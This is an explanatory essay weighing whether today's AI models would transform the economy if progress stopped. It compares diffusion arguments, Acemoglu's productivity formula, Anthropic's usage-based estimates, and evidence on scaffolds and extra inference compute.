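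Patel thinks AI research suits such a machine even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method produces a better model, which it can measure. Discoveries also carry over from one use to another. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work well for much else. He suggests measuring, among other things, how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Automated researchers could use that measure to work directly on the weakness he has complained about since 2025.

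In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responded to Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into something a machine can measure without cheating. He argued that better training data has come mainly from better filtering and from synthetic text, which AI researchers produce without being experts in other fields. This answer is reasonable for general ability but less convincing for video editing, where somebody still has to define what a good edit is.

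Another reader, who used AI every day at work and saw nothing like what Patel described, asked whether Patel had a real job in which he did the same. Patel replied that he had been arguing for a year and a half that poor learning makes the models less productive. He said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor", and he called it "totally wrong" to think that the model could automate all white-collar work.

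Patel can consistently believe both things. In his account, today's models speed up AI research, and METR, an independent evaluator, has found this happening at Anthropic. He expects that research to produce later models that learn as people do, and those models would then do the office work. If all progress stopped tomorrow, they would never arrive, leaving only systems that he thinks cannot hold most jobs. But the claim he rejected was about all white-collar work, so we can't infer from his rejection whether he would still say 25 per cent for GPT-6.

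Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also expects the transformation to come from future models, but considerably later, with a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, put Erdil's estimate of the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent, against more than 50 per cent for Kokotajlo. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could make many years' worth of research progress with a fixed supply of computers and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to rely on. But he expects fast progress in some kinds of learning, and predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games.

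## The view that the capability is real but spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think we should expect a powerful technology to spread slowly, whereas Patel called slow diffusion an excuse for weak models. Narayanan and Kapoor made their case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

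The word "normal" misleads many readers. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and it predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) compared AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution. He and Kapoor think that AI's effects depend on how people and organisations use it, and that both change slowly. They reject the idea that a superintelligent machine will soon remake the economy whatever people do.

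Narayanan also said that AI's economic potential is "already there" and "not gated by capability". Even if the models stopped improving, he would expect the barriers to come down gradually, perhaps over a couple of decades. He therefore largely agrees with Mollick about what today's models make possible, but expects the change to take about twice as long as the ten years of disruption Mollick predicted.

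### From a new model to a changed profession

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their account from older research on how innovations spread. They divide the process into invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors review recent scholarship, illustrated the theory with a legal research tool, an example that can be followed through all four stages.

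Invention is the development of a new method or model, such as a language model that handles legal texts better than earlier ones. Researchers measure progress at this stage with benchmarks, and AI famously passed the bar exam. But lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, as Narayanan pointed out in slides for the World Bank. Invention slows down when researchers all work on the same few ideas. Narayanan also thinks models have finished learning from the internet and now have to learn from being used, so slow adoption slows invention too.

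Innovation turns the model into a product. A company might, for example, connect it to a database of court rulings and build a tool that finds relevant cases and drafts a memo. The main limit at this stage is reliability. If one citation in fifty is to a case that doesn't exist, the lawyer who signs the memo has to check every citation.

In early adoption, individual lawyers start using the tool and find out what it is good for. One might learn, over months of her own cases, that it summarises rulings well but misses recent changes in tax law. A better model doesn't make those cases go any faster, and she may even have to start learning again because its mistakes will be different.

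Adaptation is the stage at which firms, courts and legislatures change. A law firm that bills by the hour loses income when research that took five hours takes one, so it has to charge differently. It also needs a new way to train junior lawyers, who used to learn by doing the research. Judges have to decide what they will accept in a filing, and legislators have to decide whether a machine may give legal advice. No single firm can settle most of this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call such changes much less certain than changes in users' habits. They cite air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century although everyone can see the harm the delay does.

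Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect faster progress in AI to bring equally fast progress in the economy, because a company can release a better model in a day but can't change how the legal profession bills its clients. In July 2026, Narayanan said that adaptation had hardly begun.

### Forty years of electric motors

Narayanan's main historical example is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David made the story famous in 1990, when economists were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly even though computers were improving quickly. David's *Computer and Dynamo* compares the computer with the dynamo, an electrical generator. Economists now call both general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy uses them and they prompt further inventions.

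Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to History News Network's account of David's paper, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. A steam-powered factory ran on a single huge engine, which drove the machines through belts that all moved at the same speed. Owners therefore stacked the machines on several floors around the engine, regardless of the order the work required.

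Replacing a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor, and changing nothing else, made little use of what electricity could do. Until about 1910, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, many entrepreneurs looked at electric drive and chose steam. The larger gains came from small electric motors, which work well, whereas small steam engines are very inefficient. Each machine could eventually have its own motor, and owners could then arrange the machines in the order in which the work passed between them. In 1899 electricity drove only about 5 per cent of the machinery in American factories, and its share did not reach half until around 1920.

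Productivity grew faster once owners had laid out their factories in this new way. Devine (1983) reported that output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and 3.1 per cent afterwards. At the first rate, output per hour doubles in about 54 years, and at the second in about 23. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attributed the acceleration to a new kind of factory, designed around electric power, that saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

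The history shows that a technology can be very important and still add little to productivity for forty years, because most of the gain comes from reorganising the work around it. Economists have since modelled this kind of delay as a "productivity J-curve". A law firm that gives everyone a chatbot and changes nothing else is like the factory owner who bought one big motor. The firm's disappointing results would be weak evidence of what the chatbot could do in a firm designed around it.

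But the analogy can't show that AI will be as important as electricity, because a technology that never becomes important also has little effect in its first decades. It also doesn't show that AI will take forty years, since a law firm doesn't have to rebuild its offices to use it. And the closest parallel to AI progress stalling now would be electrical technology that stopped improving in 1881. Electricity instead became cheaper and more widely available between 1881 and 1920, so we don't know how much factories would have gained without those improvements.

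### Reasons to expect AI to spread faster

Electricity needed power stations and wires before people could use it, but anyone with an internet connection can use a new model on the day it comes out, and more than a billion people already use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", which they judge by how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. In their 2025 guide, they noted that almost a year after ChatGPT offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day. A survey had found that most American doctors used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

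They concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and they explain why it feels much faster. In the 1990s, people waited years for computers to become affordable and often got some practice at work before buying one. Now each new capability reaches everyone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use it, even if they usually decide not to.

A later change in how people used reasoning models somewhat weakens this reply. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began to choose automatically when to reason, and use of reasoning rose dramatically even though users had not learned anything or changed their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a success for product design, which their theory allows for, but it shows that a company can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption very quickly. This is easiest when the barrier is a menu that users don't open, while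 billing, liability and court rules are harder to change with a software update.

Unlike the electric motor, AI can also help with its own adoption. A model can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and answer the staff's questions. This should make adaptation cheaper, especially for small firms that can't afford consultants. But Narayanan's account of software engineering suggests that the help may be limited. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work before AI. The rest is deciding what to build, testing, integrating and maintaining it, and taking responsibility for the result. If coding takes 33 hours of a 100-hour project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes about 70 hours.

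That estimate depends on the other two thirds staying out of AI's reach. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason to expect this, because companies can pay people to record any kind of work and use the recordings in the next training run. This argument, like the scenario Bricken and Douglas described, depends on further training, so it has little bearing on existing models.

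The economy could also change without slow firms adapting, if new firms designed around AI take their customers, just as a new factory in 1915 could have small motors from the start. Software is the best place to look for this, since new companies need little equipment and few licences. In a note on automation at Anthropic, Narayanan recalled that many people had expected firms to drop their software suppliers and build their own programs once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, he wrote, but they still need software engineers and release new features only moderately faster. This is evidence against a sudden collapse of old firms, but new firms usually take much longer than a year to displace them. They would take longest in medicine or law, where a new firm has to follow the same rules as everyone else.

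Finally, competition might force firms to adopt AI faster. *The Illusion of Constant Acceleration*, a blog post, cites Ukraine's rapid development of a drone industry and Tesla, which forced other carmakers to respond. Both examples show that organisations can change faster than they normally do, but Ukraine was fighting a war and could accept failures that a hospital or a bank could not. Competition can also waste the gains from AI. Narayanan observes that AI has made lawsuits easier to file, which creates more work for lawyers on both sides. Every law firm might then have to adopt AI quickly just to keep up, and clients as a group might be no better off.

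### Critics who are thinking of a more powerful AI

Much of the criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor concerns future systems. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that they put AI in the wrong category, because electricity gave people better tools while AI imitates thought itself. It also argues that the slowness of institutions is not evidence about AI. But it grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

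Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the opposing view as a chain of predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity took decades. The first prediction, on which the others depend, would fail if progress stopped today. Someone can therefore believe all three and still agree with Narayanan about how slowly existing models will change the economy.

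The journalist Derek Thompson comes close to this position. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), he wrote in May that the case for AI as normal technology seemed to fit much of the evidence. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, growth was average, unemployment was under 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. He then asked what would follow if the case was wrong and AI began to improve itself. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that Thompson accepted their argument about jobs and disagreed mainly about dangers such as cyberattacks. They agree that these dangers differ from the effects on jobs, since an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adapt.

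Thompson's evidence counts against predictions that AI would destroy jobs quickly. It does much less to support slow diffusion over other explanations, because we would also see average growth if Patel were right that the models can't do most jobs, or if the eventual gain were small.

### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their minds more about AI research than about the economy. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. By July 2026 Narayanan called it achievable in the lab, though he did not expect it to put people out of work immediately. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving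 quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than capabilities will.

In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the flashes of insight behind great scientific discoveries, with a few possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. That judgement already looks too confident, because AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem by the middle of November. Kapoor and colleagues now emphasise a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, as in mathematics, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Even a major proof is weak evidence against their economic argument, though, because mathematicians can use it without any hospital or law firm changing how it works.

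The new organisation also treats the delays as something people can shorten. Its founders accept that clinical trials will hold up new medicines even if AI designs them quickly, but they ask whether drug testing could become faster too. If it could, the "decades" in their forecast would depend partly on policy.

Their answer to the stalled-progress question also has a weakness, because Narayanan says that capability is no longer the obstacle but lists reliability among the obstacles that remain. He found that reliability had risen only slightly over about two years in which accuracy rose sharply. Better software around a model can catch some of its errors, but he thinks developers should also train models differently for work they do unsupervised. If firms can't rely on the models without that training, some of the missing value depends on better models.

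Narayanan and Kapoor also don't say how much growth they expect. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan compares AI with the internet, which is now part of most knowledge work but, he says, had only small effects on productivity. If AI's effects resemble those of the internet rather than electricity, nearly every office could reorganise around it and the economy might still grow only a little faster.

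## The view that the gain is modest even with wide use

Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure for how much AI will add to growth, but the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, gives a very small one. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by about two-thirds of one per cent in total over ten years. He assumes that within the decade firms will use AI for all the work where it is profitable. The gain is still small because this work is a small part of the economy and AI makes it only somewhat cheaper.

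### How Acemoglu reaches 0.66 per cent

The calculation uses Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978 that links savings in one activity to the productivity of the whole economy. In its simplest form:

TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's costs affected × average saving on those costs

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 5 per cent of a country's costs and becomes 20 per cent cheaper. The country can then produce the same output with 1 per cent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 1 per cent. The number of other industries that depend on bookkeeping doesn't change this result, because what they pay for it already reflects how much they need it. The theorem holds for small savings in an economy whose markets work reasonably well.

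MIT Stone Center's interactive web page *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the figures Acemoglu put into the formula. Tasks that AI could affect account for about 20 per cent of GDP. Of these, 23 per cent would be worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of GDP. AI would save 27 per cent of the labour costs of these tasks, and labour makes up a little over half of their total cost, so the total cost would fall by 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade, or about 0.07 per cent a year. In a $30 trillion economy, the full gain would be worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, but the yearly increase would be too small to notice in the growth figures.

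The 27 per cent is the average result of two early experiments, in which AI saved 40 per cent of the time on writing tasks and raised the output of customer-support staff by 14 per cent. The 23 per cent has a weaker basis because it comes from a study of computer vision. A firm that wants a camera system to inspect its products usually has to pay for one built for its own production line, but it can try a language model without having one built. More of the exposed tasks might therefore be worth automating with a language model.

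Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate since then. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported in June that Acemoglu expected a TFP gain of roughly 0.55 per cent over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5 per cent of tasks. The lower figure allows for tasks that are harder than those in the experiments, which mostly had clear instructions and an obvious right answer. He expected GDP to rise by more, 1 to 1.5 per cent, because it also grows when firms buy more equipment.

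In a July essay, published in Chinese by Huxiu as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), Acemoglu again predicted that AI would fully replace less than 5 per cent of work within ten years. He argued that AI is still far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs. To show how long useful products can take, he cited Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that got 95 per cent of words right in 1997. Consumers gained almost nothing from speech recognition for the next two decades, which he blamed on a corporate takeover, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems. But a program with 95 per cent accuracy makes ten mistakes in a 200-word letter, so the software itself may not have been good enough.

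Acemoglu wrote in October that current models had "impressive capabilities" and that AI was potentially transformative (Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). It is odd, then, that his estimate has hardly changed while the models have improved so much. The experiments behind the 27 per cent used models from 2023 or earlier. He could defend his estimate by arguing that AI still suits only the same few tasks, but he would have to show this for each new generation of models.

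### The same formula with other numbers

If AI affected a quarter of the economy's costs and saved 30 per cent of them, the formula would give a gain of 7.5 per cent, or about 0.7 per cent a year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel came close to this in 2024. They used the same formula as Acemoglu and got ten times his result:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
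| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value of these tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Aghion and Bunel make three judgements that are each only moderately more optimistic than Acemoglu's. Because the formula multiplies these numbers, together they turn a negligible gain into one that would roughly double recent TFP growth. They disagree with Acemoglu most about how much of the economy's work AI can affect.

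The formula can also separate the effect of slow adoption from that of limited ability. Even if the models stopped improving, better products and new habits could still raise the share of exposed tasks that are worth automating. If firms used AI for every exposed task, Acemoglu's other figures would give a total gain of 2.9 per cent of GDP (20 per cent of GDP times a saving of 14.4 per cent). That is more than four times his forecast but still small for an economy. On his estimates of exposure and savings, then, full use of the models would not be enough to transform the economy. With Aghion and Bunel's figures, full use would bring a larger gain of almost 14 per cent.

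### Anthropic's estimate from conversations with Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic estimated the savings from existing use of its model, Claude. Its researchers used Claude to estimate how long each task in 100,000 conversations would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut that time by about 80 per cent. The researchers weighted each task by the time workers in an occupation spend on it and by that occupation's share of all wages, and they assumed no gain on tasks that never appeared in the conversations.

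One estimate is that American labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 per cent a year, roughly doubling its recent growth rate, if the whole economy adopted the language models of late 2025 over ten years and the models never improved. Total factor productivity would grow by about an extra 1.1 per cent a year. This nearly answers the question of how much those models could add if progress stalled. Software developers accounted for 19 per cent of the gain, while restaurants, construction and shops contributed very little.

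Adhikari (2026) compared this work with Acemoglu's and found that the two have similar estimates of how much work AI reaches, about 18 to 20 per cent of all wages, but differ on how much faster AI makes that work. Laboratory experiments found that people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times faster with AI, whereas Anthropic's usage data implied a speed-up of 9 to 12 times. This difference explains most of the gap between forecasting gradual automation and forecasting the largest rise in American productivity since the 1990s.

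The larger speed-up is doubtful because Claude estimated the times and could not see what people did after they closed the chat. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude but the user then spends half an hour checking and correcting the result, the saving is 47 per cent rather than 80. People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. Anthropic compared Claude's estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks and found them only slightly less accurate than the developers' own estimates, but it had no such check for other kinds of work. Randomised trials, which measure the time people actually take, have mostly found smaller savings.

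Claude also fails at some tasks. Anthropic accounted for this in its January 2026 Economic Index report by measuring how often Claude succeeded. According to SaaStr's *5 Key Takeaways from Anthropic's Latest Economic Index*, the estimate of 1.8 points a year fell to 1.2 for conversations on Claude.ai and to 1.0 for the harder tasks that businesses send to the model through their own software. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* notes that success rates fell as the work became more complex. This matters a lot for the total because complex tasks are often the ones where success would save the most time.

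Converted to TFP as before, the revised figures come to about 0.6 to 0.7 points a year, almost the same as Aghion and Bunel's. But Anthropic assumes very large savings on a fifth of the work, while Aghion and Bunel assume moderate savings on a larger share. The data are a year old and models have improved since, so if progress stalled now, failure rates would probably be lower than those in the data.

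### When only half of a job gets faster

Large time savings on single tasks can mean a much smaller saving on the whole job, as in Narayanan's estimate for software projects. If AI makes half of a ten-hour job ten times faster, the job still takes 5.5 hours, which is only 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did that half instantly, the other half would still take five hours, so the job would be only twice as fast.

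Anthropic's researchers recognised this problem. AI can help a home inspector write reports, but the inspector still has to drive to the house and look at the roof. However, their formula averages the logarithms of the speed-ups, which gives a larger gain than the arithmetic above. If half of a job is done ten times faster, the formula counts the whole job as 3.2 times faster. This would be right if the worker could switch to doing more of the fast task and the extra output were worth having. But an inspector who can write ten reports in the time one used to take has no use for the other nine unless there are more houses to inspect. If most jobs are like this, even the revised estimate is too high.

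AI can also slow down the tasks that people still do. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half the time writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes all the code but the programmer debugs it half as fast because it is unfamiliar, debugging takes the whole day and AI saves no time.

By the same arithmetic, the more of a job AI already speeds up, the more valuable further automation becomes. If AI made 90 per cent of the ten-hour job ten times faster, the whole job would go more than five times faster, compared with 1.8 times when AI speeds up only half of it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar conclusion by treating production as a sequence of steps. When AI does several steps in a row, nobody has to intervene between them. A firm may therefore give AI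 a step that a person would do better, because it falls between two steps that AI already does. In their model, small improvements in AI can bring large gains when they let a firm join steps together and redesign jobs accordingly.

Bottlenecks are therefore a reason to expect less economic gain from today's models and more from better ones. A model that can do half of every job might add little to the economy, while one that could do nearly all of every job would add far more than twice as much.

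The whole economy has bottlenecks too. As AI makes some services cheaper, people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on things AI hasn't made cheaper, such as housing and care. Further savings on the cheaper services then do less to raise GDP. Farming, for example, became far more productive, and rich countries now spend so little of their income on it that doubling its productivity again would hardly affect GDP.

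### New products and faster research

Hulten's formula measures savings on what an economy already produces. An economist using it in 1900 to estimate the value of electricity could have counted cheaper lighting and factory power, but not radio or refrigerators.

Acemoglu discusses new tasks but focuses mostly on harmful ones. He estimates that using AI to manipulate people, as he thinks some social media does, could raise GDP by 2 per cent while lowering welfare by 0.72 per cent. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on LessWrong, objects that he gives no evidence that harmful new tasks will outweigh useful ones. Acemoglu leaves both kinds of task out of his final productivity figure.

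He agrees that useful new tasks could matter a great deal. He told Lichtenberg that AI would complement people if it let them do things they couldn't do before, and pointed to podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. He would like to see a tool that helps teachers predict where a pupil will struggle. His complaint is that the AI companies are mostly trying to replace people instead. This judgement about what companies will build could turn out wrong even if the models never improved, because other firms can build such tools on top of existing models.

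Faster research would matter more, because it can keep raising productivity year after year. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, distinguishes between AI that helps to produce goods and AI that helps to produce ideas, and asks under what conditions the second kind could cause an explosion in growth. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports work by the economist Ben Jones and co-authors, who estimate that output in computer science and statistics could rise as much as 15-fold if AI did all the research work that needs no physical activity. In chemistry and biology it would rise only three- or fourfold, because somebody still has to run the experiments.

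Those estimates depend on better AI, but Jones and his co-authors estimate that wide use of current AI could double research output in some fields. TFP has grown by less than 1 per cent a year since the early 2000s. If all of that growth came from research, and useful research doubled in every field, TFP growth might double as well, which would add several times as much as Acemoglu's entire forecast. The true effect would be smaller, since the doubling applies only to some fields and doubling the number of papers may not double the number of useful ideas. New discoveries also take years to reach factories and hospitals. But leaving this effect out of a ten-year forecast altogether is hard to justify.

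### Firms that AI could reorganise

Hulten's formula also leaves out how firms might change. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model these changes in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind. They distinguish competence, which is how well a person or an AI does a task such as coding, from coordination, which is how well several of them work together. In their model, greater competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims cancel out the benefit of adding workers.

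In their simplest example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

They give most of their imaginary workers a coordination score of 0.75, which makes the best size six. At a score of 0.9 it would be between 16 and 17, and at 0.99, 174. Above 1, there is no best size, because each additional worker makes the others more productive. A single giant firm staffed by copies of one AI would then take over any market with enough demand, even if the AI had only modest skill at each task. Copies of a model might cross this threshold because they can pass on everything they know without loss and have no careers of their own to consider.

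Below the threshold, teams of people can outperform an AI that scores higher than the average person. In the example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. A firm's competence depends heavily on its weaker skill, so a firm of only coders has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for both skills, and its output per person is 13.8, compared with 5.0 for the firm of only coders. A test that compared the AI with each person separately would not show this advantage.

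Raising competence has a more gradual effect. When the AI becomes better than every person at both tasks, its output gets cheaper and people move to different work, but the best size for an AI firm stays at about seven copies. Imas and colleagues think today's models are competent but coordinate poorly, and cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks. They think this poor coordination helps explain why such capable models have changed the economy so little.

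They stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. The sharp threshold follows from the equation they chose, and there is no agreed way to measure where an AI falls on their scale of coordination. Still, their model explains why the effect of AI could jump after years of modest gains, which a formula based on cost savings cannot do. It also implies that today's language models have not reached the threshold.

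### Growth forecasts that depend on better models

Forecasts of very fast growth mostly assume that AI will be able to do more and more of the economy's work. This assumption is explicit in Epoch AI's GATE model, where investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Acemoglu holds the share of tasks exposed to AI fixed, whereas in GATE a rising share drives the growth in output. If language models stopped improving, this cycle would largely stop.

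*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, shows how much depends on this share. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, the economy grows by 15 per cent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The modest scenario uses numbers close to Acemoglu's in the formula, with AI affecting 20 per cent of tasks and firms using it in a fifth of the cases where they could. In the extreme scenario, those shares are 50 and 60 per cent.

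Even economists who expect AI to improve very quickly often doubt that it will bring double-digit growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish about what AI will be able to do, but they call growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable expectation. That would still be at least twice the recent rate in most rich countries, and the forecast already assumes that AI will improve a great deal.

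Acemoglu agrees that better AI could change his conclusion. He told Lichtenberg that for huge gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI", and he doubts that it is near. He therefore disagrees with those who forecast explosive growth largely about how soon such AI will arrive. He disagrees with Aghion and Bunel about how much of the economy's work AI can affect and how much of that work is worth automating, and with Anthropic mainly about how much time the models save.

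## How much more a fixed model can be made to do

The four views differ on five questions: how much more people can get out of a model that no longer improves, whether such a model can do whole jobs, whether the people who use it produce more, how deeply they use it at work, and what the national statistics show. Mollick and Altman think most of the value of existing models is still unused, so their case depends on people being able to get much more out of a fixed model.

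### Ways to get more out of a model

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to give the product of 47 and 86 straight away, the whole calculation must fit within that amount. If it reasons step by step, it can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add the two to get 4,042. Companies now train models to reason like this without a special prompt, so their customers already get much of the benefit.

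A scaffold gives the model a list of tools it can use, such as a web search or a command that runs a program. The model writes a command to use one, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the conversation, and the model chooses its next step.

People can also have a model attempt the same task many times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Someone then has to choose among them, perhaps by running a test, using a second model to grade them, or taking the most common answer.

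Several copies of a model can work on one task together. Noam Brown, who builds such systems at OpenAI, said in an interview with Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*, that models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Sharing the work among copies saves time, but he said it is less efficient than letting one model think for longer, because no single copy has all the information.

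Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A company trains the finished model a little more on examples of the work it wants done, such as invoices that its staff have entered correctly.

### From Toolformer to Claude Code

These techniques help with different tasks, which makes them hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted their benefits into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

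compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. Researchers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 at maths and factual questions, although GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computation to train. The tools therefore gave a gain of more than 20 on those questions.

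Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Step-by-step reasoning had a gain of more than 9 on many tests. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, but some other techniques made every answer much more expensive. Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions gave a gain of more than 26 on a maths test and multiplied the cost of an answer by 200.

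A gain of 20 doesn't make a technique as useful overall as 20 times the training. Giving a model a calculator improves its arithmetic but not its letter writing, while a bigger model is usually better at both. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other people's experiments and could not say how much the techniques would help when combined. Several of the techniques are now standard features of the products that firms buy, so their gains are no longer hidden.

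More recent measurements mostly concern scaffolds for programming. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software repairs, in a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on another test, Claw-SWE-Bench, by 27.4 points, almost as much as changing the model. Outside programming, *Mingbird* (2026) cites differences of up to 28 points for a single model on GAIA, a test for general assistants.

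Differences this large can come simply from how a scaffold is connected to the test. In the Claw-SWE-Bench study, one scaffold scored 19.1 per cent when the researchers connected it minimally and 73.4 per cent when they connected it fully. Liu and Han (2026) give this example in *What Does a Harness Buy?* and add that earlier comparisons rarely checked how much a score changes when the same model runs twice in the same scaffold.

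One study ran seven models in three popular scaffolds and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks, as did rerunning the same one. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, solved 36 to 38 of the 45 in every run. A DeepSeek model scored 87 to 89 per cent on editing 400 spreadsheets, whichever scaffold it used. Costs varied more, and for one model the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

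There were exceptions. One scaffold, OpenCode, scored 14 points higher than a simpler scaffold with one model but about 9 points lower with another, apparently because it did not let that second model finish answers that ran over the length limit. A firm might therefore get a substantial one-time gain by testing a few scaffolds with the model it uses.

Scaffolds may still matter for larger projects. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Beyond the Model* (2026) that an elaborate scaffold helped weaker models most on software repairs. One elaborate scaffold beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. When the task was to write a whole program, however, only the stronger models made good use of the extra features. Adding better tools, specialised helpers and other components to a minimal scaffold raised the scores of two strong models by 6 to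 7 points.

The ideal test of what would happen if model progress stalled is to keep the model fixed while improving the software around it, called a scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold this way. Scores did not improve significantly, and token use nearly doubled. This counts against Mollick's expectation that better surrounding systems would keep reducing errors and costs. But popular scaffolds have more than two new releases a day, so 35 releases may represent less than three weeks of work, and Mollick was thinking of years.

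### More tokens and more tries

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models gain from more computation per task. Models received ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens and could submit up to 999 answers to each question. Scores rose substantially in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and expert-level general knowledge, among other fields. Newer models usually scored higher with these large budgets and solved harder tasks, so ordinary tests may increasingly understate what the best models can do.

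In half of the main experiment, the researchers told the model after each submission whether it was right. This feedback helped most on the expert questions and on software repairs, where a model could use it to guide its search. An employee who asks a model for a market analysis cannot tell it whether each attempt is right.

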